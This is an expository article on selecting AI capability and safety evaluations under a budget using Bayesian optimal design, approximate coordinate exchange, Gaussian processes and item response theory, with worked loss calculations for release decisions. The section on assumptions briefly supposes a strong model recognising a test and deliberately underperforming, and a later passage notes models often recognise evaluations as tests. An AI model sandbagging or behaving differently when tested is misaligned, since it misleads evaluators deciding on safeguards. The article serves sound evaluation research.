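# Choosing AI evaluations under a fixed budget with Bayesian optimal design, Gaussian process emulation and coordinate exchange

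## The problem of choosing evaluations under a budget, and the method in outline

An AI evaluation is a test or set of tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Capability evaluations measure skills such as programming or finding security flaws, while safety evaluations measure conduct, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Developers, regulators and outside auditors run both kinds before a model's release, and the results inform decisions about whether to release it and with what safeguards. The budget usually doesn't cover every available test, so the evaluator has to choose which ones to run.

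Bayesian optimal design is a statistical theory of such choices. It rates each possible set of tests by how badly the evaluator's decision is expected to turn out if it is based on that set. Approximate coordinate exchange (ACE) is an algorithm that searches for a set with a good rating. The statisticians Antony Overstall and David Woods devised it for experiments in science and industry.

### The size of the problem

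In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), Toby Pilditch of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calculates how many calls an evaluation can take. A suite of 200 tasks, with 1,000 questions in each and five attempts at every question, takes one million calls to a single model. Comparing that model with others takes more calls, and the testing starts again with each new release.

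Running a model on a multiple-choice question costs very little, but agentic tests, in which the model works through many steps with software tools, can be expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public testing project, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks (standard collections of test questions). That paid for one pass through all the tests. Eight passes, enough to give some indication of how consistently the agents succeed, would cost roughly $320,000.

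The evaluator also has to decide how long to let each attempt run. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a set of hacking tasks, about 8% of which the agent solved only when it could use ten million tokens or more (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A tester who stopped earlier would have recorded those tasks as failures. The same money can therefore buy more questions, more attempts at each question or longer attempts. Common practice makes this choice crudely, by giving every question the same number of attempts.

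Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the cost of some fixed-question benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while nearly preserving the models' ranking, though for agent benchmarks the factor is only 2 to 3.5. But a release decision seldom depends on a ranking. It is more likely to depend on whether one particular model has crossed some threshold, and the questions that best separate twenty models may not be the ones that settle this. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to specify which decisions depend on an evaluation before they start to build it, and Bayesian design gives them a mathematical way to follow that advice.

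### Trials, beliefs and losses

An item is one question, prompt or task. A trial is one attempt by the model at one item, so five attempts at the same item make five trials. A test suite is the full list of trials to run, together with their settings, such as the difficulty of the item or the number of tokens allowed. Statisticians call a test suite a design. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) divides evaluation into selecting the items, scoring the answers and combining the scores. Bayesian design is mainly about selecting the items, but it requires the evaluator to specify in advance how the scores will be used.

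To illustrate the other terms, suppose an evaluator must decide whether a model needs an extra safeguard against use in hacking. For simplicity, assume the model is either weak, succeeding in 10% of attempts at a certain kind of hacking task, or strong, succeeding in 50%. Those percentages are the response model, the assumed probability of each result given the model's unknown properties and the test's settings. Based on earlier models, the evaluator judges that this one has a 25% chance of being strong. That judgement is the prior, the probability distribution for the unknown properties before any results come in. If the model then fails its first three trials, Bayes's rule lowers the chance that it is strong to about 5%, and this revised distribution is called the posterior.

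The loss assigns a number to each possible outcome of the decision. For example, the loss might be 1 for adding an unnecessary safeguard, 12 for releasing a strong model without the safeguard, and 0 for a right decision. Without testing, the evaluator's best choice is to add the safeguard. There is a 75% chance that it is unnecessary, so the expected loss is 0.75.

Two trials do not improve on this. Even if the model fails both, the chance that it is strong is still about 9%, which is too high to drop the safeguard at these stakes. No result could change the decision, so an evaluator who could afford only two trials would do better to save the money. With three trials, the average loss falls to about 0.58, because three failures would justify release without the safeguard. This average is taken over the prior and all the results that the suite might produce, and is called the suite's expected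 loss.

Real suites have too many possible results for sums like these. A hundred pass-or-fail trials can come out in about 10<sup>30</sup> ways. Monte Carlo averaging replaces the full sum with simulation. A program draws a possible model from the prior, draws results that such a model might produce on the suite, works out the decision that would follow and records the loss. It repeats this a few thousand times and averages the losses. The real model is never run, so the simulation uses only the evaluator's own computing. The average varies slightly from run to run, and this noise can hide the difference between two similar suites.

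A Gaussian process helps with the noise. It is a probability model for an unknown smooth function. *MALBO* (2025) gives the textbook definition, in which the function's values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution, and a covariance rule sets how strongly the values at any two points are correlated. The evaluator computes the noisy average at perhaps twenty values of one setting, such as the difficulty of one item. The Gaussian process then predicts the whole curve, including between those points, on the assumption that similar difficulties lead to similar losses. Statisticians call a quick prediction like this an emulator of the quantity that is slow to compute, which here is the expected loss.

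### Five steps

ACE puts these pieces together. Its basic unit is the coordinate, one adjustable setting of one trial, for example the token limit in the seventeenth trial. Carried over from its existing uses to the testing of an AI model, the procedure would run like this:

1. Set a loss for each combination of decision and truth, including the cost of the tests if that varies.
2. Set a response model, and a prior for whatever is unknown about the model under test.
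3. Take any test suite that the budget allows, even a random one, and simulate its expected loss.
4. Pick one coordinate, hold all the others still, simulate the expected loss at a range of values of that coordinate, and smooth the results into a curve with a Gaussian process.
5. Move the coordinate to the lowest point of the curve if a fresh simulation supports the change, then go on to the next coordinate, and keep going round the suite until the expected loss stops falling.

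The evaluator calls the real model only after the fifth step. Woods, Overstall and colleagues (2016) argue in *Bayesian design of experiments for generalised linear models and dimensional analysis* that when experiments are expensive, making one even slightly smaller will often save more than the computing costs. They had industrial experiments in mind, but the argument seems likely to hold for agentic tests that cost hundreds of dollars each. It seems much less likely to hold for multiple-choice questions.

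### Where the method comes from

Statisticians had the idea of choosing an experiment by its expected consequences before they had a practical way to do it. *Bayesian Experimental Design* (Chaloner and Verdinelli, 1995) reviewed a scattered literature and showed that its various criteria fit a single decision-theoretic scheme. Most of this literature uses expected utility, which is expected loss with the sign reversed. Outside simple cases, statisticians could not calculate the quantity they were supposed to optimise.

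Two other papers from the same period supplied the missing parts. *The coordinate-exchange algorithm for constructing exact optimal experimental designs* (Meyer and Nachtsheim, 1995) introduced an algorithm that improves a design by changing one setting of one run at a time. Earlier procedures chose runs from a list of candidates that grew exponentially with the number of factors. With ten or more factors, the new algorithm was typically at least a hundred times faster than the standard ones, and its designs were no worse. The statistical package JMP still uses it in its design tool (JMP, *Coordinate-Exchange Algorithm*, 2026).

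To handle the noise, Müller and Parmigiani (1995), in *Optimal-Design via Curve-Fitting of Monte-Carlo Experiments*, simulated the utility at a number of designs, fitted a smooth surface to the results and looked for the best point on that surface. One of their two applications was choosing test shocks when surgeons implant a heart defibrillator. The method is impractical for large designs. A design with 50 runs and four settings in each has 200 coordinates, too many to fit a useful surface from a practical number of simulations.

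Overstall and Woods (2015) combined the two ideas in *Bayesian Design of Experiments using Approximate Coordinate Exchange*, published in *Technometrics* in 2017. Because the search changes only one coordinate at a time, the smoothing fits a curve instead of a surface. Their examples include the timing of blood samples in drug studies and experiments with pass-or-fail results. The pass-or-fail experiments are the closest in form to AI evaluations. Woods and colleagues restated the method in terms of expected loss and tried it on examples including the flight time of paper helicopters.

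The algorithm is also available as acebayes, a free package for the statistical language R. The largest general designs in the earlier work that Overstall, Woods and Adamou (2017) cite for comparison had four coordinates, and the package handles designs with nearly a hundred times as many. The maintainer last updated the package in September 2025.

### Has anyone used it on AI evaluations?

Apparently no one has used ACE to choose tests of an AI model. Searches of arXiv and the wider web in early December 2026 found no published example. In other fields, *Bayesian design for mathematical models of fruit growth* (2024) applies the algorithm to agriculture and lists several earlier applications, and *Bayesian Design for Sampling Anomalous Spatio-Temporal Data* (2024) uses it to plan environmental sampling.

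The closest AI example is *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* by Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), who studied systems in which a language model answers questions using documents supplied by a search step. They varied eight of the many engineering choices in such a system, which gave 30,720 possible combinations. They estimated that testing every combination would have cost about $600,000 in model-call fees. They used coordinate exchange to pick 242 combinations and ran 167 of them. The whole study, including many further experiments, cost about $5,200.

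The study used classical coordinate exchange, with no prior, no decision loss and no emulator. It used the method to choose which systems to build, whereas an evaluator chooses which questions to ask. Still, it shows that coordinate exchange is practical at this scale. It also shows that a design that is optimal as a whole can stop being optimal when some of its runs fail, as agentic tests often do. The 242 planned runs were enough to estimate how every pair of choices interacts. The researchers then dropped 63 runs after a side experiment suggested that one option made no difference, and another 12 failed on time limits. Estimating all the interactions directly takes 232 parameters, too many for the 167 runs that remained.

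Other work on AI models uses some of the same components as ACE. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) shortens a safety benchmark by adding, at each step, the item that most improves the precision of the estimates for a set of earlier models. It uses a response model and searches one item at a time, but it aims for precise scores and does not include the decision. The open-source tool Bocoel chooses questions with Bayesian optimisation, a related search technique. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) is about a different subject despite its title, because the language model asks the questions.

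ACE's absence from AI testing is weak evidence against it, because Bayesian designs are rarely used in practice in any field. Woods and colleagues attribute this to slow algorithms, complicated software and some experimenters' reluctance to "bias" a design with prior information. But the absence does mean that any claim about how well ACE would choose AI evaluations has to be inferred, partly from other fields and partly from these related methods.

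### Two assumptions

That inference depends on two assumptions, both used in the hacking example. The first is a fixed response model, which means that the evaluator specifies how results depend on the model's properties, and the model under test then behaves as specified. The calculation there assumed that a strong model succeeds half the time. If a strong model recognised the test and held back, so that it succeeded in only 10% of attempts, three failures would give no evidence about whether the model was strong. The chance that it was strong would still be one in four, but the evaluator would calculate 5%.

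The other assumption is that trials are independent, meaning that once the model's properties are known, the result of one trial does not help to predict the next. Three attempts at the same item may well violate this assumption. In the extreme case where they always succeed or fail together, three failures provide no more evidence than one. The chance that the model is strong is then about 16%, and at the stakes above, releasing the model without the safeguard is the wrong decision. ACE does not require independence, and Overstall and Woods used it to find designs for pass-or-fail experiments whose results come in related groups. But the evaluator has to include the dependence in the response model beforehand, because the simulations can only reproduce what that model contains.

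## Stating the decision and the loss

In the hacking example, the loss was 1 for an unnecessary safeguard and 12 for releasing a strong model without one. These losses affect the choice of tests as well as the final decision. Two evaluators who hold the same beliefs about a model but assign different losses can choose different test suites.

### The expected-loss formula

Let *s* stand for a test suite, *y* for the results it produces and *θ* for the unknown properties of the model under test. Woods and colleagues define the optimal suite as the one that minimises

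*L*(*s*) = ∫∫ ℓ(*s*, *y*, *θ*) *p*(*y* | *θ*, *s*) *p*(*θ*) d*θ* d*y*

Here *p*(*θ*) is the prior and *p*(*y* | *θ*, *s*) is the response model. The loss ℓ(*s*, *y*, *θ*) measures how bad the outcome is if suite *s* produces results *y* when the true properties are *θ*. The two integrals average the loss over the prior and the possible results, as in the hacking example. Overstall and Woods designed their algorithm to work with any loss, so the user has to choose the loss.

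When a decision follows the tests, the results matter only through the action that the evaluator takes after seeing them. If there are finitely many possible results and kinds of model, the formula becomes

*L*(*s*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> min<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*θ*</sub> ℓ(*a*, *θ*) *p*(*y* | *θ*, *s*) *p*(*θ*)

where *a* is an action, such as releasing the model or withholding it. For one possible result, the evaluator adds up the loss of each action over the kinds of model, weighting each kind by the probability that the model is of that kind and gives that result. The smallest total is the one that counts, because the evaluator will choose that action. The expected loss is the sum of these smallest totals over all the results.

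In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) trace this two-stage view to the founding works of decision theory, published between 1950 and 1972. They observe that in much of the later literature, researchers dropped the second stage and looked for experiments that reduce uncertainty in general. That is one reason the standard losses don't include a decision.

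### Three losses

Self-information loss is log *p*(*θ*) − log *p*(*θ* | *y*, *s*). It is low when the results raise the probability that the evaluator gives to the model's true properties. Its average, with the sign reversed, is the expected information gain, measured in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) traces this criterion to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956. Expected information gain does not change when *θ* is rescaled, and it suits exploratory testing, when the evaluator wants to learn about a model but has no particular decision to make.

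Squared-error loss is (*θ* − E[*θ* | *y*, *s*])<sup>2</sup>, the squared gap between the true value and the evaluator's best estimate after the tests. It suits an evaluator who has to publish a figure, such as a success rate on hacking tasks. An error of ten points counts four times as much as an error of five, and overestimates count the same as underestimates. That symmetry is often wrong for safety work. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth, 2026) gives the example of safety-critical settings, where one might want to penalise optimistic predictions more than pessimistic ones, and derives rules for choosing data under such lopsided losses.

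The loss for a wrong decision is a short table of penalties, as in the hacking example. It suits release decisions and any other choice with known options. It is harder to write down than the generic losses, because someone has to decide how many unnecessary delays are as bad as one unsafe release.

Choosing a generic loss doesn't avoid that question. *Action-BED* (Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth, 2026) proves that minimising a standard measure of uncertainty is always equivalent to minimising the loss of some later decision. For information gain, that decision is which probability distribution to report, with the report scored by a logarithmic rule. An evaluator who maximises information gain before a release decision is therefore solving a different decision problem.

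This can change the design a great deal. Huan and colleagues describe placing a single sensor to measure a substance drifting through a square region. The best position for finding the source differs markedly from the best position for predicting the later concentration at a given spot. But designing for the wrong goal need not do much harm. Go, Qian and Yoon (2026), in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, compared designing for information gain with designing for the decision on problems such as epidemic management and drug dosing. The range of designs that served the decision almost equally well was much wider than information gain had indicated.

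### Two tests and a budget of two

The best choice of tests can depend on the loss used, as a small example shows. Suppose that a model is unsafe with probability 0.2. Releasing an unsafe model incurs a loss of 5, withholding a safe one incurs a loss of 1, and the right decision incurs no loss. Test A costs 1 and flags an unsafe model with probability 0.3 and a safe one with probability 0.05. Test B costs 2 and flags an unsafe model with probability 0.6 and a safe one with probability 0.2. The budget is 2, so the evaluator can run A once or twice, or B once.

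With no test, the expected loss is 0.2 × 5 = 1.00 for releasing the model and 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 for withholding it, so the evaluator withholds it. The next table applies the formula to the two suites that use the whole budget, treating the two runs of A as independent trials.

| Suite and result | Probability: unsafe, with this result | Probability: safe, with this result | Loss from releasing | Loss from withholding | Better action |
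|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B once, no flag | 0.080 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 0.640 | Release |
| B once, flag | 0.120 | 0.160 | 0.600 | 0.160 | Withhold |
| A twice, no flags | 0.098 | 0.722 | 0.490 | 0.722 | Release |
| A twice, one flag | 0.084 | 0.076 | 0.420 | 0.076 | Withhold |
| A twice, two flags | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.090 | 0.002 | Withhold |

Adding the smaller loss from each row gives 0.400 + 0.160 = 0.560 for B and 0.490 + 0.076 + 0.002 = 0.568 for two runs of A. A single run of A gives 0.740. B is the best choice by a narrow margin.

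The generic losses rank the suites in the opposite order. To calculate the squared error, let *θ* be 1 for an unsafe model and 0 for a safe one.

| Criterion | No test | A twice | B once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain, in bits (higher is better) | 0 | 0.120 | 0.084 |
| Expected squared error (lower is better) | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.140 |
| Expected decision loss, if an unsafe release costs 5 | 0.800 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
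| Expected decision loss, if an unsafe release costs 10 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Two runs of A yield more information because A seldom flags a safe model, so its flags are stronger evidence that a model is unsafe. One flag in two runs raises the chance that the model is unsafe from 20% to 52.5%, and two flags raise it to 90%. A flag from B raises it only to 43%. But at these stakes the evaluator should withhold the model whenever the chance exceeds one in six, which it does after any of these results. The extra certainty from A therefore adds bits of information without changing the decision.

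The decision loss depends on how often each suite leads to each mistake. With B, the evaluator releases an unsafe model 8.0% of the time and withholds a safe one 16.0% of the time. With two runs of A, the figures are 9.8% and 7.8%. B therefore reduces the loss from releasing unsafe models by 0.018 × 5 = 0.090 and increases the loss from withholding safe ones by 0.082.

If releasing an unsafe model incurs a loss of 10, the evaluator should release only when the chance that it is unsafe is below one in eleven, or 9.1%. A clean result from B lowers the chance only to 11.1%, and two clean results from A lower it only to 12.0%. The evaluator therefore withholds the model whatever the results, and both suites are worth nothing for this decision. Their information gain is the same as before, so an evaluator maximizing it would spend the whole budget on A.

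Some comparisons hold whatever the loss. Three runs of A are at least as good as two for any decision, because the evaluator can ignore the third result. David Blackwell proved a general version in 1953. One suite is at least as good as another in every decision problem exactly when the second suite's results can be reproduced by adding random noise to the first's. Neither B nor two runs of A meets this condition relative to the other. B is better when the loss from an unsafe release is 5, and two runs of A are better when it is 4 (0.470 against 0.480). The evaluator has to specify the loss to choose between pairs like this.

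The example sets a fixed limit on the price of the tests and leaves that price out of the loss. Woods and colleagues point out that a loss designed for a specific problem can include the cost of each run. If each unit of price added 0.05 to the loss, the loss for B would be 0.66, which is still lower than the loss from not testing. Above 0.12 per unit, the evaluator would do better to skip the tests and withhold the model.

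### Rare and severe failures

The two tests in the example flag unsafe models fairly often, but many safety tests look for failures so rare that they usually find none. Suppose a model fails each of *n* independent trials with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound because, if the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact number of trials needed to exclude a 1% rate as 299.

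A failure rate below 1% can still mean many failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. By this calculation, 300 trials without a failure are compatible with nearly 10,000 failures in a million queries. Excluding a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) comment that "zero is not a rate" in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, where they typically saw no failures in 2,000 runs of a fine-tuned model.

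How much a clean result, meaning no harmful responses, should change the evaluator's mind depends on the harm rates being compared. Kaur considers whether a benchmark of 520 prompts can distinguish a given harm rate from half that rate. If the evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the higher rate is the true one, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2% when the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but only to about 16% when they are 0.1% and 0.05%.

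For the rarest failures, the expected loss depends almost entirely on the prior and the severity the evaluator assigns. A hidden fault might cause one serious failure in every 10,000 uses of a model that people will use a million times. An evaluator who gives the fault a 1% chance of being present expects one failure on average. After 300 trials without a failure, that estimate falls to 0.97. A colleague who gives the fault a 10% chance starts at ten expected failures and ends at 9.7. The trials lower both estimates by only about 3%, so the two still differ by a factor of ten. If the colleague also considers each failure ten times as bad, their expected losses differ by a factor of a hundred, and no affordable number of these trials would make them agree.

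A different kind of test can provide more evidence than a longer run of the same one. Kaur gives the hypothetical case of an attack procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against the model under test, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to achieve the same reduction if it had to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. Judging the attack procedure also requires knowing its success rate against safe models, because if that were 90% too, a failure would provide no evidence either way.

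Reichherzer and colleagues instead adjust a model's output probabilities to reverse the effect of its safety training, measure the failure rate where failures have become common, and extrapolate back to the safety-trained model. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs, the method estimated rates as low as about one in 100,000. In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities before and after safety training, which an outside evaluator may not have.

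All these rates describe behaviour on the test prompts, whereas the loss comes from behaviour in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluations provide little evidence about how often models will behave badly after release, partly because models can often recognise them as tests. They take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the failures. This method predicted failure rates after release better than testing on prompts chosen for difficulty.

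### Who sets the loss

The figures of 5 and 1 in the example are judgements about the interests of developers, users and the public, and a statistician has no special authority to make them. Developers make them implicitly when they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, find that companies have set these thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification. Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking refers to additional expected harm, OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, and Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has none. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists this inconsistency as an unsolved problem. It also notes that some regulations require companies to give their reasons for releasing a model. Publishing a table of losses would be one way to do so.

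Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as a common unit. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. As a reference point, they use California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds help in estimating the loss from releasing an unsafe model, although they apply to a single incident, whereas expected harm is an annual total. The laws give no figure for the loss from withholding a safe model. Testing also burdens some companies more than others, and *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends weighing that burden relative to a company's size and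 capacity.

Sometimes one party designs the tests and another acts on the results, as when a developer tests a model and a regulator decides whether to approve it. The regulator's rule for turning results into actions then replaces the minimum over actions in the formula. Blackwell's guarantee no longer holds, and extra information can increase the expected loss. In the version of the example where an unsafe release has a loss of 10, suppose that the regulator approves any model with a clean result. Running B then gives an expected loss of 0.08 × 10 + 0.16 = 0.96, which is worse than the 0.80 from withholding the model untested.

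Iqbal and Rainforth simulated a similar conflict. A manufacturer inspects a batch of goods for a sceptical customer, who accepts the batch only if at least 80% sure it is good. A plan designed as if the manufacturer would make the decision stopped inspecting too early, and the customer accepted fewer than 1% of the batches. Its average loss was 0.648, worse than the 0.524 from inspecting at random. A plan designed with the customer's rule in mind had an average loss of 0.265.

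### Checking how far the choice depends on the loss

Since nobody knows the right losses exactly, the evaluator should find out which values would change the choice of tests. In the two-test example this takes a few lines of algebra. If the loss from withholding a safe model is fixed at 1, two runs of A are the better suite when the loss from an unsafe release is less than about 4.6. B is better between 4.6 and 8, and above 8 neither suite can change the decision. The choice also depends on the prior. With a loss of 5 for an unsafe release and 1 for withholding a safe model, B is better only if the prior probability that the model is unsafe is between about 19% and 29%.

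Where the ranking changes, the two suites are equally good, so a small error in the loss makes little difference. The choice matters more at a cost of 7.5, where B still lowers the expected loss from 0.80 to 0.76 but two runs of A no longer lower it at all. For a large suite, the evaluator can run the search under several plausible losses and then calculate how each resulting suite performs under the others. A suite that is close to the best under all of them is a safer choice than one that is best under one loss and poor under the others.

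Anterola and colleagues check their own estimates this way. They start from $500 billion for the annual harm from cybercrime without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Throughout that interval, offering a highly capable hacking model to the general public adds more than $1 billion in expected annual harm. Whether limiting access to vetted customers would keep the added harm below $1 billion depends on values the researchers had to assume. An evaluator using their model could reasonably treat the public release as the more settled question and spend the test budget on measuring how well the vetting works.

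Woods and colleagues warn against choosing a design by a single number, particularly when it comes from a generic loss that may not capture the experiment's aims. They suggest using the optimal designs to draw up a shortlist and then comparing the candidates on other merits. In the example, B and two runs of A differ by only 0.008, so both would make the shortlist. An evaluator who expected to reuse the results for a decision with different stakes might reasonably choose the two runs of A for their additional information. One who doubted that two runs of the same test are independent might prefer B, since its expected loss does not depend on that assumption.

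## Choosing a response model and a prior

Two runs of test A were slightly worse than one run of test B, assuming A flags 30% of unsafe models. If the true figure were 40%, two runs of A would be clearly better, with an expected loss of 0.438 against 0.560 for one run of B. ACE compares suites only by their simulated results, so the rates the evaluator assumes determine which tests count as informative.

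With two tests, an evaluator can consider each test's success rate separately. To choose from thousands of items, with token limits and other settings to adjust, the evaluator needs a formula that gives the probability of success for any combination of items and settings. Researchers use several kinds of formula for AI models. The choice depends largely on what the evaluator knows about a test before running it, such as how earlier AI models scored on it, how long it takes a person, or which other tests it resembles.

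### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory (IRT) comes from the study of human exams. It gives each test-taker an ability, *θ*, and each item a difficulty, *b*. In the one-parameter logistic model, the probability of success is

*p* = *σ*(*θ* − *b*), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

An AI model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher it succeeds 73% of the time, and if one unit lower, 27%. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, *a*, which sets how steeply success rises with ability:

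*p* = *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

With a discrimination of 2, the same two models succeed 88% and 12% of the time. If strong models fail a badly worded item almost as often as weak ones do, its discrimination is near zero. For multiple-choice questions, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) also fits a version with a guessing parameter *c*, where *p* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*)). With four options, *c* is about 0.25.

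The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. The evaluator therefore fixes the scale by convention, for example by giving earlier AI models a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Any threshold in the loss must use the same scale. A threshold such as "succeeds on half of these reference tasks" is easier to defend than "has an ability above 1.3", and the formula converts one into the other.

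Fisher information measures how precisely a result can pin down an unknown parameter, at a given value of that parameter. For a pass-or-fail trial, it is the squared slope of *p* with respect to ability, divided by the variance of the result. In the two-parameter model the slope is *ap*(1 − *p*) and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the information is

*I* = *a*<sup>2</sup>*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> / (*p*(1 − *p*)) = *a*<sup>2</sup>*p*(1 − *p*)

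For a given discrimination, an item's information is highest when *p* is 0.5. When an item is very easy or very hard for a model, the curve is nearly flat, so a change in ability hardly alters the chance of success. The results also vary less there, which helps, but the squared slope shrinks faster than the variance. An item that the model passes 90% of the time gives 36% as much information as one it passes half the time, and an item it passes 99% of the time gives 4% as much.

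Information adds up over independent trials, and the variance of an unbiased estimate of ability can't be less than one divided by the total. A hundred trials with *p* = 0.5 and *a* = 1 give a total information of 25, so the standard error is at least 0.2. The same precision would take about 278 trials on items that the model passes 90% of the time.

The rule of aiming for a 50% success rate has exceptions. An item with a discrimination of 2 that the model passes 90% of the time provides more information (0.36) than an ideally difficult item with a discrimination of 1 (0.25). With four-option guessing, information peaks at a success rate of about 68%, and the peak is 38% lower. If the decision depends on whether ability exceeds a threshold, the most useful items over a long suite are those that discriminate well near the threshold, because mistakes are most likely there. All these figures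 depend on the unknown ability, so a Bayesian design has to average over the prior.

A single ability may be too few. Someone testing for hacking risk might want separate abilities for finding flaws and for exploiting them. The multidimensional version replaces *θ* with a weighted sum:

*p* = *σ*(*a*(*k*<sub>1</sub>*θ*<sub>1</sub> + … + *k*<sub>*d*</sub>*θ*<sub>*d*</sub> − *b*))

The weights *k*, or loadings, describe how much the item draws on each ability. Fisher information becomes a matrix, so the evaluator has to specify which ability estimates or predictions should be precise. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, fitted such a model, with one general ability that affected every item and several narrower ones, to the results of 65 language models on 109,564 items. Given a new language model's answers to 16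 well-chosen items, it predicted that language model's scores on 112 tasks it had not taken, with an average error below seven percentage points. A single-ability model did worse. Their main analysis left out reasoning models, though a preliminary check suggested that the results apply to them too. Estimating extra abilities also requires results from enough earlier language models, which may be a problem for expensive agentic tests that only ten or so have taken.

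### Task length

An IRT difficulty comes from the results of AI models that have already tried the item, so a newly written task doesn't have one. The time a skilled person needs can serve as a substitute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, does this for software tasks. Professionals attempt the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the task's length, the curve is

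*p* = *σ*(*β*(log<sub>2</sub> *h* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*))

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls with each doubling of task length. If *β* is 0.7 and the horizon is eight hours, the agent succeeds on 89% of one-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. This is again an IRT model, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the task length as the difficulty. An evaluator can use it to add new tasks at the lengths where they should be most informative.

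Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the curve on METR's data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AI models. A single slope shared by all the models predicted held-out results better than a separate slope for each on 11 of 12 measures. They then replaced the straight line in log length with a flexible curve, which did better than the shared-slope version on all 12. The flexible curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a 3-minute one. A design search based on the straight line would treat those two tasks as quite different in difficulty.

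That flat stretch matters little for current frontier models, whose horizons are many hours long. But there could be another among the longer tasks that now matter, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that checks on a straight-line model would not detect it.

Tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on around a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator who gave every two-hour task the same 50% chance of success would overestimate how much they could learn from repeated attempts at one task. Nguyen and Fithian deal with this by giving each task its own difficulty, centred on the value predicted from its length.

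The time a task takes humans does not always predict well how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and that another group found the same across a broad range of economically relevant work. For those tasks, the evaluator needs another way to predict difficulty.

### Similarity between tests

Besides smoothing the expected loss in ACE, a Gaussian process can serve as the response model, describing how an AI model's score varies from test to test. The evaluator first gives each test a position, *x*. This is often an embedding, a list of numbers that a text encoder computes from the test's wording, so that tests with similar meanings end up close together. A common rule for the covariance between the scores at *x* and *x*′ is

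*k*(*x*, *x*′) = *s*<sup>2</sup> exp(−‖*x* − *x*′‖<sup>2</sup> / 2*l*<sup>2</sup>)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *l* sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Suppose the evaluator expects a score of 60% on each of two tests, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the rule gives a correlation of 0.8. If the model scores 40% on one test, and that score is precise, the prediction for the other falls to 44% and its standard deviation to 12 points.

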